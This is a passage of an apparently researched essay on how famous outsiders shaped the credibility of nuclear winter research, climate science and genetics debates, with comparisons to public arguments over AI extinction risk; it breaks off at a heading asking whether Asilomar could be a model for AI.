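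Sagan's fame helped his colleagues. The director of the NASA centre where three of them worked had objected to the research because he was afraid of antagonising the Reagan administration, but he dropped his objections after Sagan intervened. Sagan later debated nuclear winter before Congress and discussed it with Pope John Paul II. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev named him in 1988 as an influence on arms control. Governments and scientific bodies also paid for large studies, including one by about 300 scientists from more than 30 countries.

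Many people came to think of nuclear winter as Sagan's personal theory, and their opinion of it depended on their opinion of him. Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that Teller called Sagan a "propagandizer". Teller did not directly deny that smoke could cool the planet, but said the uncertainties were too large for anyone to know. He also promoted a missile defence programme that would have made little sense if a successful first strike could starve the attacker. At a congressional hearing in 1985, Sagan gave a Pentagon report on nuclear winter a "D". The defence official Richard Perle replied that he wouldn't even give Sagan's testimony an "F", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on 'Nuclear Winter' Study*. Yet the Pentagon had accepted much of the basic finding about smoke from nuclear fires.

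Not all the critics of nuclear winter were defending weapons programmes. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a hostile blog post, quotes George Rathjens of MIT, who called nuclear winter the worst misrepresentation of science to the public in his memory. The climatologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in *Nature* in 1986 that the subject had become notorious for its lack of scientific integrity. Martin (1988) argued in *Nuclear winter* that politics had probably influenced both sides, including some of the assumptions in the models and the criticisms of them.

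### Milder forecasts and the Kuwait fires

In *Nuclear winter reappraised* (1986), the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model in which winds spread the smoke, rain removed some of it and oceans kept the land warmer. Summer temperatures on northern continents fell by very roughly 10°C in the model, whereas the original forecast had been for falls of up to about 39°C in continental interiors. They thought the chance of human extinction from such a climate was vanishingly small, but they still expected serious damage to harvests, which could starve people in countries far from the war.

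In November 1986, Seitz wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that the nuclear winter theory was dead (*The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*). He opened with Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions require higher standards of evidence. Thompson and Schneider had refuted the theory's most extreme version, but a summer 10°C colder than normal could still destroy crops across much of the Northern Hemisphere.

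Sagan himself did more damage to the nuclear winter theory in January 1991. During the Gulf War, he said on the television programme *Nightline* that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells would have effects very similar to those of the 1815 eruption of the volcano Tambora. The year after that eruption, crops failed in North America and western Europe. Food shortages seemed to him to be "in the cards", especially for South Asia. He also wrote in a newspaper that the smoke could cool much of the Northern Hemisphere and demonstrate the theory, according to the Dallas Morning News' *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992).

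Iraqi forces set hundreds of wells on fire, but the disaster Sagan had described did not happen. Kuwait was sometimes 20°F (11°C) colder than normal, but the Asian monsoon did not fail. Discover (1992) explains why the smoke did less than Sagan expected. Black smoke absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises, a process called self-lofting. If it reaches the stratosphere, above the rain clouds, it can stay there for months or years. The Kuwaiti smoke was only about half as dark as expected and mixed with water, so rain probably washed it out sooner. Most of it rose only about two miles, as the atmospheric scientist Richard Small had predicted. Crews also put out the last fire in November, sooner than some early estimates, which ran as long as three years.

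Turco and Crutzen, both atmospheric scientists, had made similar forecasts, so this was not simply a celebrity getting ahead of the specialists. But the three men's forecasts were not independent, because they relied on much the same ideas about how smoke behaves, and some of their figures came from small experimental fires. British and German teams used more detailed simulations of how the smoke would spread and came close to the actual result.

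Turco later called comparisons with nuclear winter irrelevant, because the fires produced less than 1% as much smoke as a full-scale nuclear war would. He had a point about the quantity, but Sagan had told the public that the fires could demonstrate the theory, so people who had trusted it because of Sagan had a fair reason to trust it less.

### What modellers think now

Research on nuclear winter largely died down after the Cold War and revived in the 2000s, partly because India and Pakistan were expanding their arsenals, according to Johns Hopkins APL (2024). In *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019) simulated a war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. In the simulation, the average global surface temperature fell by more than 8°C, and much of the Northern Hemisphere was below freezing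 in summer. That average includes the oceans, which cool slowly, so temperatures inland could have fallen much further.

The soot estimate came from a scenario with 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each, or 440 megatons. That is less than a tenth of the explosive power in Sagan's main scenario, so his claim that a fairly small share of the world's arsenals could cause a nuclear winter has modern support. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine*, estimated that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, and more than 2 billion after one between India and Pakistan. Modellers have also studied damage to the ozone layer, which would let more ultraviolet radiation reach the ground. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that an India-Pakistan war would cause thousands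 of additional skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia, a tiny number compared with the famine estimates.

Coupe and colleagues compared their results with those of an older model and found broad agreement. But both simulations started with 150 million tonnes of soot already high in the atmosphere, so the agreement is evidence about what such soot would do, not about whether a war would put it there. Researchers at Los Alamos, a US weapons laboratory, have predicted much less soot and milder effects from a regional war. Evidence from real fires is mixed. The smoke over Kuwait stayed low, but in 2017 smoke from a forest fire in British Columbia absorbed sunlight and rose from about 12 km to above 20 km within a few weeks.

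Ross, a historian, sides with the university scientists and notes that the weapons laboratories benefit from an aggressive nuclear strategy. That is a reason to examine the laboratories' work closely, but it isn't evidence of how much smoke a burning city produces. Toon co-authored both the 1983 paper and the recent simulations, so his reputation is also at stake.

The most authoritative recent review is the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which Congress requested. The committee ran no simulations of its own and did not say how much any particular war would cool the Earth. Its largest scenario involved 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as in the 150-million-tonne simulation, and it thought a country would more plausibly use about half of its arsenal than all of it. Some of the largest uncertainties it found were in how fires and their smoke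 behave, and it asked government agencies to have different teams run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results. The questions the committee left open suggest that Malone was too optimistic when he wrote in *Nuclear Winter*, decades earlier, that the international study of 1985 had resolved the scientific issue.

Scientists still broadly agree with the mechanism that Sagan publicised, in which enough soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet severely. They disagree about how much soot would get there, so the certainty with which he sometimes described it has not held up. His suggestion that humans could go extinct has held up least well. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, considers it unlikely that a nuclear war would cause extinction directly.

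### Pairing a famous name with work that others can check

In 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote a warning about AI with the AI researcher Stuart Russell. They offered no probability, date or experiment, so critics mostly argued about whether physicists should be discussing AI at all. In the nuclear cases, Einstein could point Roosevelt to a manuscript, and Turco and his colleagues published numbers that rival teams tried to improve on within three years. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which gave machine learning researchers problems to test on existing systems, did not appear until 2016. The nuclear cases suggest that the AI warnings would have met less resistance if a paper like that had come first.

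A spokesman's claims can still hurt a theory's credibility when other scientists can check the work behind it. Thompson and Schneider were able to correct the temperatures in the *Science* paper, but Sagan still tied the theory to the Kuwait fires. Some of his opponents later disputed climate science too. The four episodes are also a poor sample because they are all famous, so they leave out eminent scientists whose warnings nobody noticed.

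Fame did not bring nuclear winter research lasting support either. According to the notice for Toon's lecture, no US federal agency has developed a research programme on nuclear winter in 40 years, and scientists have written only tens of papers on it, compared with thousands on the extinction of the dinosaurs. AI safety researchers had less to test in 2014, but private donors paid for much of their field's growth. Nuclear winter researchers depended more on governments, and a government that is prepared to use nuclear weapons has little reason to fund research into whether using them would starve its own people.

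## What did eminent outsiders do to the credibility of climate science?

In the late 1980s, some of the physicists who had attacked nuclear winter research turned to climate change. They were challenging a field with decades of data, whereas Hawking and Musk drew attention to AI safety when it barely existed as a field. Charles Keeling had been measuring carbon dioxide in the air since 1958, and by 1979 scientists at the US National Academy of Sciences were warning that burning fossil fuels would change the climate. In 1988 governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the research. The IPCC concluded in 1995 that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible" human influence on the global climate.

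### The physicists of the Marshall Institute

Robert Jastrow, William Nierenberg and Frederick Seitz founded a think tank, the George C. Marshall Institute, in 1984 to defend President Reagan's missile defence programme. Jastrow was an astrophysicist, Nierenberg had worked on the atomic bomb, and Seitz was a solid-state physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences. The historian Oreskes (2015) describes in *From nuclear winter to climate change* how the three men told journalists that experts were divided over the programme and that dissenters deserved equal time, although most American scientists opposed it. They then used the same argument about nuclear winter and climate change.

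Fred Singer, a physicist who had worked on weather satellites, made similar arguments about the ozone layer and the climate. *Merchants of Doubt* (Oreskes and Conway, 2010), the best-known history of these campaigns, describes industry representatives and other sceptics claiming that ozone depletion isn't real, or is real but harmless, or that volcanoes cause it. Oreskes and Conway think the physicists' motive was mainly political. According to NYU's summary of the book, free-market ideologists feared that regulation would speed up a slide into socialism.

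Seitz's most damaging intervention was *A Major Deception on Global Warming* (Seitz, 1996), a June 1996 article in *The Wall Street Journal* in which he accused IPCC authors of altering a chapter after reviewers had approved it. He wrote that the changes deceived policymakers and the public, whatever the authors had intended, and that he had never seen "a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". When the AIP's magazine *Physics Today* covered the dispute, it listed his three presidencies. None of them involved climate research, but a former head of the National Academy could plausibly claim to know how peer review should work. The chapter's lead author replied that he had made the changes in response to reviewers, as the rules required. Forty scientists supported his reply, including the chapter's other three lead authors, but the newspaper printed it without their names.

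Nierenberg's role in *Changing Climate*, a 1983 Academy report, is disputed. He chaired the committee that wrote it, and Oreskes and two co-authors argued in 2008 that he had steered it away from a growing consensus for political reasons. His son Nicolas and two colleagues examined how the committee worked and concluded in *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel) that the whole committee agreed with the report and that it matched the science of the time. Nicolas has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but if they are right, his father was not yet dissenting from specialists in 1983. The dispute does not affect the account of Seitz's article or of the petition he promoted two years later.

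### The Oregon Petition

In 1998 the biochemist Arthur Robinson invited American scientists to sign a petition against the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions. Signatories agreed that there was "no convincing scientific evidence" that these gases were causing catastrophic heating of the atmosphere or would do so in the foreseeable future.

Seitz wrote the petition's covering letter, *Research Review of Global Warming Evidence*, and signed it as past president of the National Academy of Sciences. Robinson enclosed an article laid out almost exactly like a paper in the Academy's journal. The Academy's council responded in its *Statement of the Council of the NAS Regarding Global Change Petition* (1998) that the petition had nothing to do with the Academy, that no peer-reviewed journal had published the article, and that the Academy's own experts had recommended prompt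 action on warming. Eleven days earlier, the Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobby group, had said in its newsletter *Climate Watch* (1998) that more than 15,000 scientists had signed, "including at least one former president" of the Academy.

Anyone with a bachelor's degree in an eligible subject, including food science, medicine and mechanical engineering, could sign the OISM petition. By 2016 the organisers claimed 31,487 signatures, 9,029 of them from people with doctorates, according to Snopes. Skeptical Science's *The tricks employed by the flawed OISM Petition Project to cast doubt* counts 39 climatologists among the signatories, or about one in 800. Pranksters also added *Star Wars* characters and the pop singer Geri Halliwell, whom they gave a doctorate.

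In 2001 *Scientific American* tried to contact 30 of the petition's signatories who claimed doctorates in climate-related science, and could identify 26 of them. Eleven still agreed with the petition, but only one of those was an active climate researcher and only two others had relevant expertise. Six said they would no longer sign, three didn't remember the petition, five never answered and one had died.

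Skeptical Science estimates that about 10.6 million Americans had earned an eligible degree since 1970. If only 1% of them rejected dangerous warming, that would be 106,000 people, more than three times as many as signed. The petition is therefore compatible with 99% of science graduates disagreeing with it, but it doesn't show that they did, because most of them probably never saw it. The wording is also a problem because a climate scientist who was sure that humans were warming the planet could still have doubted that the result would be "catastrophic".

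### Dyson, Giaever and Clauser

The eminent physicist Freeman Dyson was a more careful dissenter. He accepted that carbon dioxide from human activity caused some warming, but he distrusted climate models and thought scientists underrated the gas's benefits for plants. He had studied the subject in the 1970s, calculating how many trees it would take to absorb the excess carbon dioxide. Yet he told an interviewer in 2009 that he didn't know much about the technical facts and objected mainly to climate scientists' intolerance of criticism. By Ballantyne's standard, his limited knowledge should also have made him less confident in his judgment of the models.

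Ivar Giaever, who shared the 1973 Nobel Prize in physics for work on superconductors, resigned from the American Physical Society in 2011 because it had called the evidence for warming incontrovertible. The next year he told young scientists in Lindau, Germany, that he had learned about the subject by spending perhaps half a day on Google. John Clauser, who shared the 2022 physics prize for experiments on entangled particles, said in 2023 that there was no climate crisis and argued that clouds regulate the Earth's temperature far more strongly than modellers allow. Specialists can test this claim about physics, but he had not put it through peer review.

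By contrast, 36 other laureates signed a declaration in favour of cutting emissions at the 2015 meeting in Lindau, and the total later reached 76. They said they were not speaking as climate experts, so their signatures add little independent evidence about the climate. But they directed the public to that evidence by referring readers to the IPCC.

### Counting papers and citations

*Expert Credibility in Climate Change* (Anderegg, Prall and colleagues, 2010) compared the expertise of the two sides using a list of 1,372 researchers. It classed people as "convinced" that humans had caused much of the recent warming if they had contributed to the IPCC's 2007 report on the physical science or signed a statement supporting action, and as "unconvinced" if they had signed a sceptical statement. When researchers with at least 20 climate publications were ranked by how much they had published, only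 2% of the top 50 were unconvinced, 3% of the top 100 and 2.5% of the top 200. The four most-cited papers of each convinced researcher averaged 172 citations, compared with 105 for the unconvinced.

Michael Levi, an energy policy specialist who thought the sceptics were wrong, objected in Slate that these counts don't measure expertise. If journals were shutting sceptics out, as many of them claimed, even expert sceptics would have short publication lists. Citation habits also differ between fields. Dyson's most-cited paper, on particle physics, had 749 citations. Several dozen climate researchers had papers with more, but few scientists would call those papers more impressive than his.

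Anderegg and colleagues replied that nobody had produced evidence of suppression. They also compared qualifications, which journal editors do not control. In a sample of the unconvinced, 30% had no documented doctorate in a natural science, compared with an estimated 5% of researchers publishing on climate. Only three of the 1,372 people were in both the convinced and unconvinced groups, and two had signed a statement by mistake. The results were also similar when the team counted only people who had signed statements, instead of assuming that IPCC authors were convinced.

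In *What do climate scientists think?* (2010), the climate scientists Gavin Schmidt and Eric Steig considered the rankings reasonable despite the flaws of citation databases. They defended checking the credentials of anyone who claims scientific expertise, though Steig worried that some of the classifications behind the study were inappropriate. They noted that greater expertise on one side doesn't show that its preferred policy is right.

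Levi's comparison with Dyson is a good objection to using citations to measure scientific talent. It matters less for Goldman's question of who knows this particular subject, because citations of particle physics papers aren't evidence of knowledge about the climate. Carbon Brief (2026) avoids the problem in a newer ranking by counting only citations from within a database of 1.8 million climate publications. The finding of near-unanimity doesn't depend on counting papers either. A 2009 survey of earth scientists found that 97% of actively publishing climate researchers thought human activity was a significant cause of changing temperatures.

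### Who got into the news

*Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists* (Petersen, Vincent and Westerling, 2019) compared 386 prominent contrarians with the 386 most-cited climate scientists. The contrarians were people who had spoken at conferences of the Heartland Institute (a think tank that disputes climate science), helped write a rival to the IPCC's report, or been profiled by a website that tracks climate denial. The researchers searched about 100,000 English-language media articles on climate change for all 772 names.

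| | Contrarians | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Articles in all media | 26,072 | 17,530 |
| Articles in 30 mainstream outlets | 2,482 | 2,463 |
| Articles in all media, published researchers only | 16,670 | 15,896 |
| Articles in 30 mainstream outlets, published researchers only | 1,619 | 2,235 |
| Citations to their climate research, published researchers only | 130,833 | 992,206 |

The contrarians appeared in 49% more articles than the scientists overall, but in almost the same number of articles in mainstream outlets. Only 224 of the contrarians had published any climate research. When Petersen and colleagues compared those 224 with the 224 most-cited scientists, the scientists appeared in 38% more mainstream articles. But the scientists had more than seven times as many citations, so the contrarians still got far more coverage than their research would explain.

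The 49% figure is easy to misread because the two groups were chosen differently. Many of the contrarians were listed because they campaigned in public, while the scientists were listed because other scientists cited them. The contrarians also included politicians and business people, whom reporters quote for other reasons. In a later *Addendum*, Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2020) agreed that it would be tautological to conclude only that such contrarians get more publicity. They also counted every mention of a name, including critical ones. The two groups' nearly equal visibility in mainstream outlets is more informative, because the scientists represented nearly all specialists and the contrarians only a few percent.

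Members of the public underestimate how far specialists agree. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* reports that their average estimates of agreement are 57–67%, when the actual figure is about 97%. It suggests prominent dissenters as one reason, citing the 1995 Leipzig Declaration, which Singer organised. Many of its 105 signatories worked in unrelated fields, and 12 denied having signed. People may also guess low because they follow their party or don't know, so experiments on balanced news coverage can test the effect of dissenters better than these estimates can.

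### Did Gore and Thunberg help?

Al Gore, the former US vice-president, was the most prominent outsider on the specialists' side. His film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006. The economist Grant Jacobsen found that over the next two months, purchases of carbon offsets, which pay for emission cuts elsewhere, rose by 50% in areas within ten miles of a cinema showing the film, relative to other areas. He found little evidence that the buyers bought offsets again a year later. The psychologist Jessica Nolan surveyed filmgoers and found that they knew more and were more concerned after watching, but a month later their good intentions had not necessarily led to action. People who paid to see the film were also unlikely to be hostile to Gore in the first place.

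Al Gore may have made some Americans more sceptical about global warming. In the late 1990s, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to tell Gallup that its effects had begun, but by 2008 Democrats were more than 30 points more likely to say so. The gap had started to widen before Gore's film An Inconvenient Truth came out in 2006, so he cannot be the whole cause. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula compared news coverage with opinion over time and found that Republicans became more sceptical after hearing more from Democratic politicians. Their finding covers Democratic politicians in general, but Gore was among the best known. He probably raised concern among people who already trusted him and helped make global warming a party issue for others.

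Evidence on the Swedish activist Greta Thunberg is weaker. In a representative survey of 1,303 US adults, Anandita Sabherwal and colleagues found that people more familiar with her were more willing to take part in climate activism, partly because they had more faith in collective action. This held across the political spectrum but may have been stronger among liberals. The survey cannot show that Thunberg caused this willingness, since people who already want to protest have more reason to follow news about her. She became famous as a schoolgirl and had no scientific standing. When the US Congress invited her to testify in 2019, she submitted an IPCC report and asked members to listen to the scientists.

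Critics could also check Gore's claims against the IPCC's reports. In 2007 an English judge ruling on whether schools could show Gore's film found it broadly accurate but listed nine errors or exaggerations relative to mainstream science. Teachers who showed the film had to give pupils guidance on them.

### Who can claim the comparison with AI?

Both sides of the argument over AI risk can compare their opponents to the climate contrarians. Sceptics can liken Hawking and Musk to Seitz. Calo complained that people without formal training were spreading fears of an AI apocalypse. Anderegg and colleagues argued similarly when they wrote that a vocal cardiologist's opinion counts for much less than an oncologist's in choosing a cancer treatment.

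Believers in AI risk have made the opposite comparison, likening doubt about the risk to doubt about climate change. Dafoe and Russell argued in 2016 that Etzioni's reasons for dismissing superintelligence would also justify ignoring climate change. In 2018 the risk researcher Seth Baum warned that AI companies could promote doubt about superintelligence, as tobacco and oil companies had done about smoking and climate change, though he thought most of the scepticism up to then was honest.

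The sceptics' comparison fails because machine learning specialists were not united against the famous outsiders. Most climate researchers contradicted Seitz, whereas few machine learning researchers in the 2016 survey dismissed Russell's argument outright. The comparison works better for claims of urgency, since most respondents thought that working on the field's other problems was more valuable.

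The believers' comparison fails for a similar reason. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers split roughly evenly on whether the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was at least 10%. Someone who puts it lower therefore agrees with about half the field, while only about 3% of publishing climate researchers would side with someone who denies that humans are warming the planet. LeCun, unlike Giaever, is also an expert on the technology he discusses. Baum's point about money is stronger, because AI companies now have far more to lose from regulation than they did in 2018. But a company's financial interest in promoting doubt is not evidence that a particular doubter is wrong or insincere.

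The 97% agree about what has caused warming so far, whereas the AI researchers were estimating the chance of something unprecedented. Climate scientists agree much less about how likely warming is to make civilisation collapse.

### Is there an IPCC for AI?

The nearest equivalent to the IPCC is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. Like IPCC authors, its writers summarise published research and do not recommend policies. About 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominate members of an advisory panel, but Bengio and his writers decide what to publish. Governments must approve the IPCC's summary line by line, which takes longer and can weaken the wording but makes the conclusions harder for them to disown. The UN also created its own scientific panel on AI in 2025, so Bengio's report may not remain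 the main assessment.

A journalist can already use the report to check some claims. It describes wide disagreement about loss of control, which contradicts both a celebrity who says that experts agree AI will end humanity and an executive who says that no serious expert is worried. But it cannot settle whether Hinton or LeCun is right about extinction. The IPCC could contradict Seitz in 1996 because it was summarising decades of temperature records and tests of what had caused the warming. AI researchers have no comparable record for systems that nobody has built.

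An assessment body can also become a target. Seitz attacked the IPCC's procedures as well as its conclusions, and the AI report is easier to attack because its chair signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. Its writers' best defence would be to show how they had dealt with reviewers' objections, as the IPCC authors did.

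## What did eminent outsiders do to public debates about genetics?

In the early 1970s, the molecular biologists who were inventing genetic engineering warned the public about it themselves, so no famous outsider had to. They had learned to cut DNA with enzymes that leave "sticky" ends, which let a piece from one species join a piece from another. They copied the combined DNA, called recombinant DNA, by putting it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut.

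*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) traces the alarm over gene splicing to 1971, when the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to splice genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, called to warn him that bacteria carrying such genes might infect people, and Berg postponed part of the experiment.

Three years later, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and experiments that would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Two of the eleven signatories, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had developed the technique,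 so the request applied to their own work. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, every researcher observed the moratorium.

### The rules from Asilomar

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. Berg chose whom to invite, and most were molecular biologists. That was a weakness, because whether an altered bacterium could start an epidemic is also a question about infectious disease. By Ballantyne's standard, even the inventors of the technique were partly trespassing when they judged it. When the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson asked one panel which of its members had handled organisms that cause epidemics, the panellists admitted they had too little experience.

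They agreed to match the level of containment to each experiment's estimated hazard. On the last morning, only four or five people voted against the provisional statement. One of them was James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter. The next day, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

The NIH's full guidelines followed in mid-1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks and exit showers (P4), and three levels of biological containment. At the second biological level, EK2, researchers had to use a strain of *E. coli* so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At the third, they had to check this by feeding the bacteria to animals. The NIH could relax the rules as evidence came in.

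### George Wald and the citizens of Cambridge

Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who had won a Nobel Prize for research on vision, thought a crowded city was the wrong place for it. A faculty committee approved the research, and Wald took the matter to the city council. Kendall reports in *For Wald, Science Sets the Stage* that some colleagues thought it self-righteous of him to go to the mayor after failing to persuade his peers.

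In *Should Recombinant DNA Work End?*, Wald (1976) said that a change to a single amino acid in a protein takes about six million years on average to become normal in a species, whereas biologists could now move whole genes overnight. This comparison shows that the technique is fast, but doesn't show that it is dangerous. He also cited 423 infections and three deaths over 25 years at Fort Detrick, a military laboratory with very careful containment. The figures are good evidence that containment leaks, but because researchers there had handled highly infectious agents, they are poor evidence that a weakened laboratory strain would make anyone ill.

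Wald's best argument needed no expertise in genetics. The guidelines required insect control at every level of containment, and Harvard's biology building was full of ants that nobody could get rid of. He also made the value judgment that scientists may ask any question they like but may not endanger other people to answer it.

Other laureates disagreed with Wald. In *The Nobel Letters*, Joshua Lederberg (1976) defended the research to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci. Lederberg had won his prize for discovering that bacteria can exchange genes, so his expertise was much closer to the question than Wald's. But a councillor who knew only that both men had Nobel Prizes had no reason to trust one over the other.

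The council held hearings on 23 June and 7 July 1976 before overflowing crowds. It then voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. The city manager decided against a board of scientists, because scientists were the ones in dispute and few of them had open minds about it. He also rejected mixing advocates with neutral members, because the advocates would spend their time trying to persuade the others. He chose residents with no stake in the research, including a nurse, a structural engineer and a former mayor who ran a business. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) reports that the city's health commissioner gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest.

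The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. One member, Sheldon Krimsky, later wrote that scientists who called the research free of risk had often argued from analogy or from narrow data. In January 1977 the members unanimously recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines with extra precautions, such as using the weakened EK2 strains in all P3 experiments. The council enacted nearly all of their recommendations in February and banned P4 work.

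Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that both Wald and his main opponent, the biochemist Matthew Meselson, praised the board, although Wald still opposed the research. Wald's fame had helped get the subject a public hearing, and the board then reached its own conclusion.

### How the feared hazards turned out

Within about four years, researchers had carried out more than 250 studies with recombinant DNA and reported no harm to people or the environment. Altered bacteria competed poorly with their unaltered relatives. Infectious disease specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain could not settle in a healthy gut, and that adding a bit of foreign DNA could not make it dangerous. By then, some signatories of the 1974 letter thought their original fears were exaggerated.

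The tests of whether the bacteria could survive are better evidence that the experiments were safe than the lack of accidents, which laboratory containment could also explain. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during much of the controversy, thinks it unfair to judge the decisions at Asilomar by what researchers learned afterwards. The rules stayed largely unchanged until the end of 1978, which delayed some experiments. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked in the field from the start, told The Harvard Crimson that the fear was both overblown and underblown, because people worried about accidents and ignored deliberate misuse.

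The scientists' early alarm also caused them trouble later. Wald asked why colleagues told him he was having bad dreams when they had spent three years discussing the same dangers. In 1981, residents of neighbouring Somerville met to consider a biotechnology company's proposed laboratory. A city alderman asked how they should feel about the research if it had frightened experts only five years before.

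Cambridge's strict rules on recombinant DNA eventually helped the biotechnology industry. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) found that Biogen chose the city in 1980 partly because Cambridge had already had its fight over recombinant DNA, while neighbouring communities might still have theirs. Biogen even worked with officials to revive the ordinance, which the city had repealed by accident. *Consensus from Controversy* (Feldman and Lowe, 2008) likewise argues that the ordinance made the city business-friendly, which anchored the industry there.

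### William Shockley on race and intelligence

William Shockley, who shared the 1956 Nobel Prize in physics for the transistor, had no training in genetics. In the 1960s he began to argue that Black Americans scored lower on average in IQ tests largely because of their genes. He used the word "dysgenics" for the supposed decline of the population caused by "genetically disadvantaged" people having children, and suggested paying people with below-average IQs to volunteer for sterilisation.

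Shockley's eminence got him a hearing that few amateurs could have had. He was a member of the National Academy of Sciences, and Science's *Racial Studies* (1967) reports that he used a talk there to call for a study of disadvantaged children adopted by other families. *Academy group will review Shockley notion* describes a closed-door shouting match at a later meeting, after which the Academy agreed to form a committee on his proposals. In October 1973 a Harvard law forum invited him to debate Roy Innis, leader of the Congress of Racial Equality, but protests by Black law students led to its cancellation. Time then described his theory to a national readership, so the protests probably did not reduce the attention he got.

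The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the best-known scientific answer in 1970, replying to the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who had made a similar argument about race the year before. Both sides relied on heritability, which is defined within a single population:

heritability = variance due to genetic differences ÷ total variance

Lewontin imagined planting seed from one genetically varied bag in two plots, one with good soil and one with poor soil. Say the plants grow to between 140 and 160 cm in the good plot and between 90 and 110 cm in the poor one. If the soil within each plot is uniform, all the height variation within a plot is genetic and heritability is 100%. Yet the 50 cm gap between the plots' averages is entirely due to soil. So even a very high heritability of IQ among white Americans would not show that genes explain a gap between groups who live in different conditions.

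The argument does not prove that the gap has no genetic cause, and geneticists did not claim that it did. In 1976 the Genetics Society of America resolved that there was no convincing evidence either way. Its members also condemned racism, but said they did so out of respect for each individual, not because of any special expertise. They added that even real genetic differences would not justify discrimination. The controversy has since kept returning, as the title of Serpico's history, *The Cyclical Return of the IQ Controversy* (2021), suggests. Today the scientific consensus is that genes do not explain the gap.

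Deferring to geneticists would not always have protected people from beliefs like Shockley's. Provine (1986), in *Geneticists and Race*, found that in the first quarter of the twentieth century most geneticists thought races differed in important inherited mental traits. By the 1970s geneticists had better reasons for caution, and people who examined those reasons did not have to trust the profession.

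The episode made a legitimate subject harder to discuss. In March 1971 an Academy member wrote to a British colleague who had misread the Academy's statement on Shockley. The member had to explain that he considered research on genes, environment and intelligence valid and important. The sociologist Aaron Panofsky later argued that the race controversy isolated behaviour geneticists from other geneticists. He attributed this mostly to the fight over Jensen's article, so Shockley's share of the damage is uncertain. Shockley's fame also won him few followers. When he ran for the US Senate in 1982 to warn about dysgenics, he received less than 1% of the vote in the Republican primary.

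### A prince and 107 laureates on modified crops

In 1998 the then Prince Charles wrote in a British newspaper that genetic modification took mankind into realms that belong to God alone. Ten years later he predicted that modified crops would cause the biggest environmental disaster of all time. The first claim is religious, so no safety test could refute it. The second is a forecast he had no expertise to make. He probably helped make opposition respectable in Britain. But many Europeans already distrusted official assurances about food, because ministers had told them beef was safe before scientists linked it to a fatal brain disease.

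In June 2016, 107 Nobel laureates entered the argument on the other side. Their open letter told the environmental group Greenpeace to stop campaigning against genetically modified crops, especially Golden Rice, which scientists had engineered to supply vitamin A. They wrote that no one had confirmed any case of harm to people or animals from eating such crops, and asked how many poor people must die before the world considered the opposition a "crime against humanity". The organiser, Richard Roberts, was a molecular biologist who had attended Asilomar. But the signatories included 24 physics laureates, eight economists and a winner of the peace prize, and few of them had studied crops.

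Six weeks earlier, the National Academies had published a much more useful assessment. A committee of 20 specialists, including plant scientists and social scientists, had reviewed more than 900 publications and heard from 80 speakers. It found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones, so the laureates were right about food safety. But their letter left out two of the committee's other findings: there was little evidence that the crops had made American yields rise faster, and herbicide-resistant weeds had become a major problem for farmers.

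The letter also gave a weak account of why farmers could not yet grow Golden Rice. Activists had destroyed a field trial in the Philippines in 2013, but the plants had also produced disappointing yields. Greenpeace replied that the rice was still not for sale after 20 years of research, and kept campaigning against it. The Philippines approved commercial growing in 2021, but a court stopped it in 2024 after a petition by Greenpeace and farmers' groups.

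There is no sign that the letter changed public opinion either. In a Pew survey just before it, 39% of American adults thought genetically modified foods were worse for health than other foods, and by 2018 the share had risen to 49%. Something else may have caused the rise, and the share might have risen further without the letter. Experiments that test messages about these foods can isolate the effect of a message better than national surveys can.

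### Could Asilomar be a model for AI?

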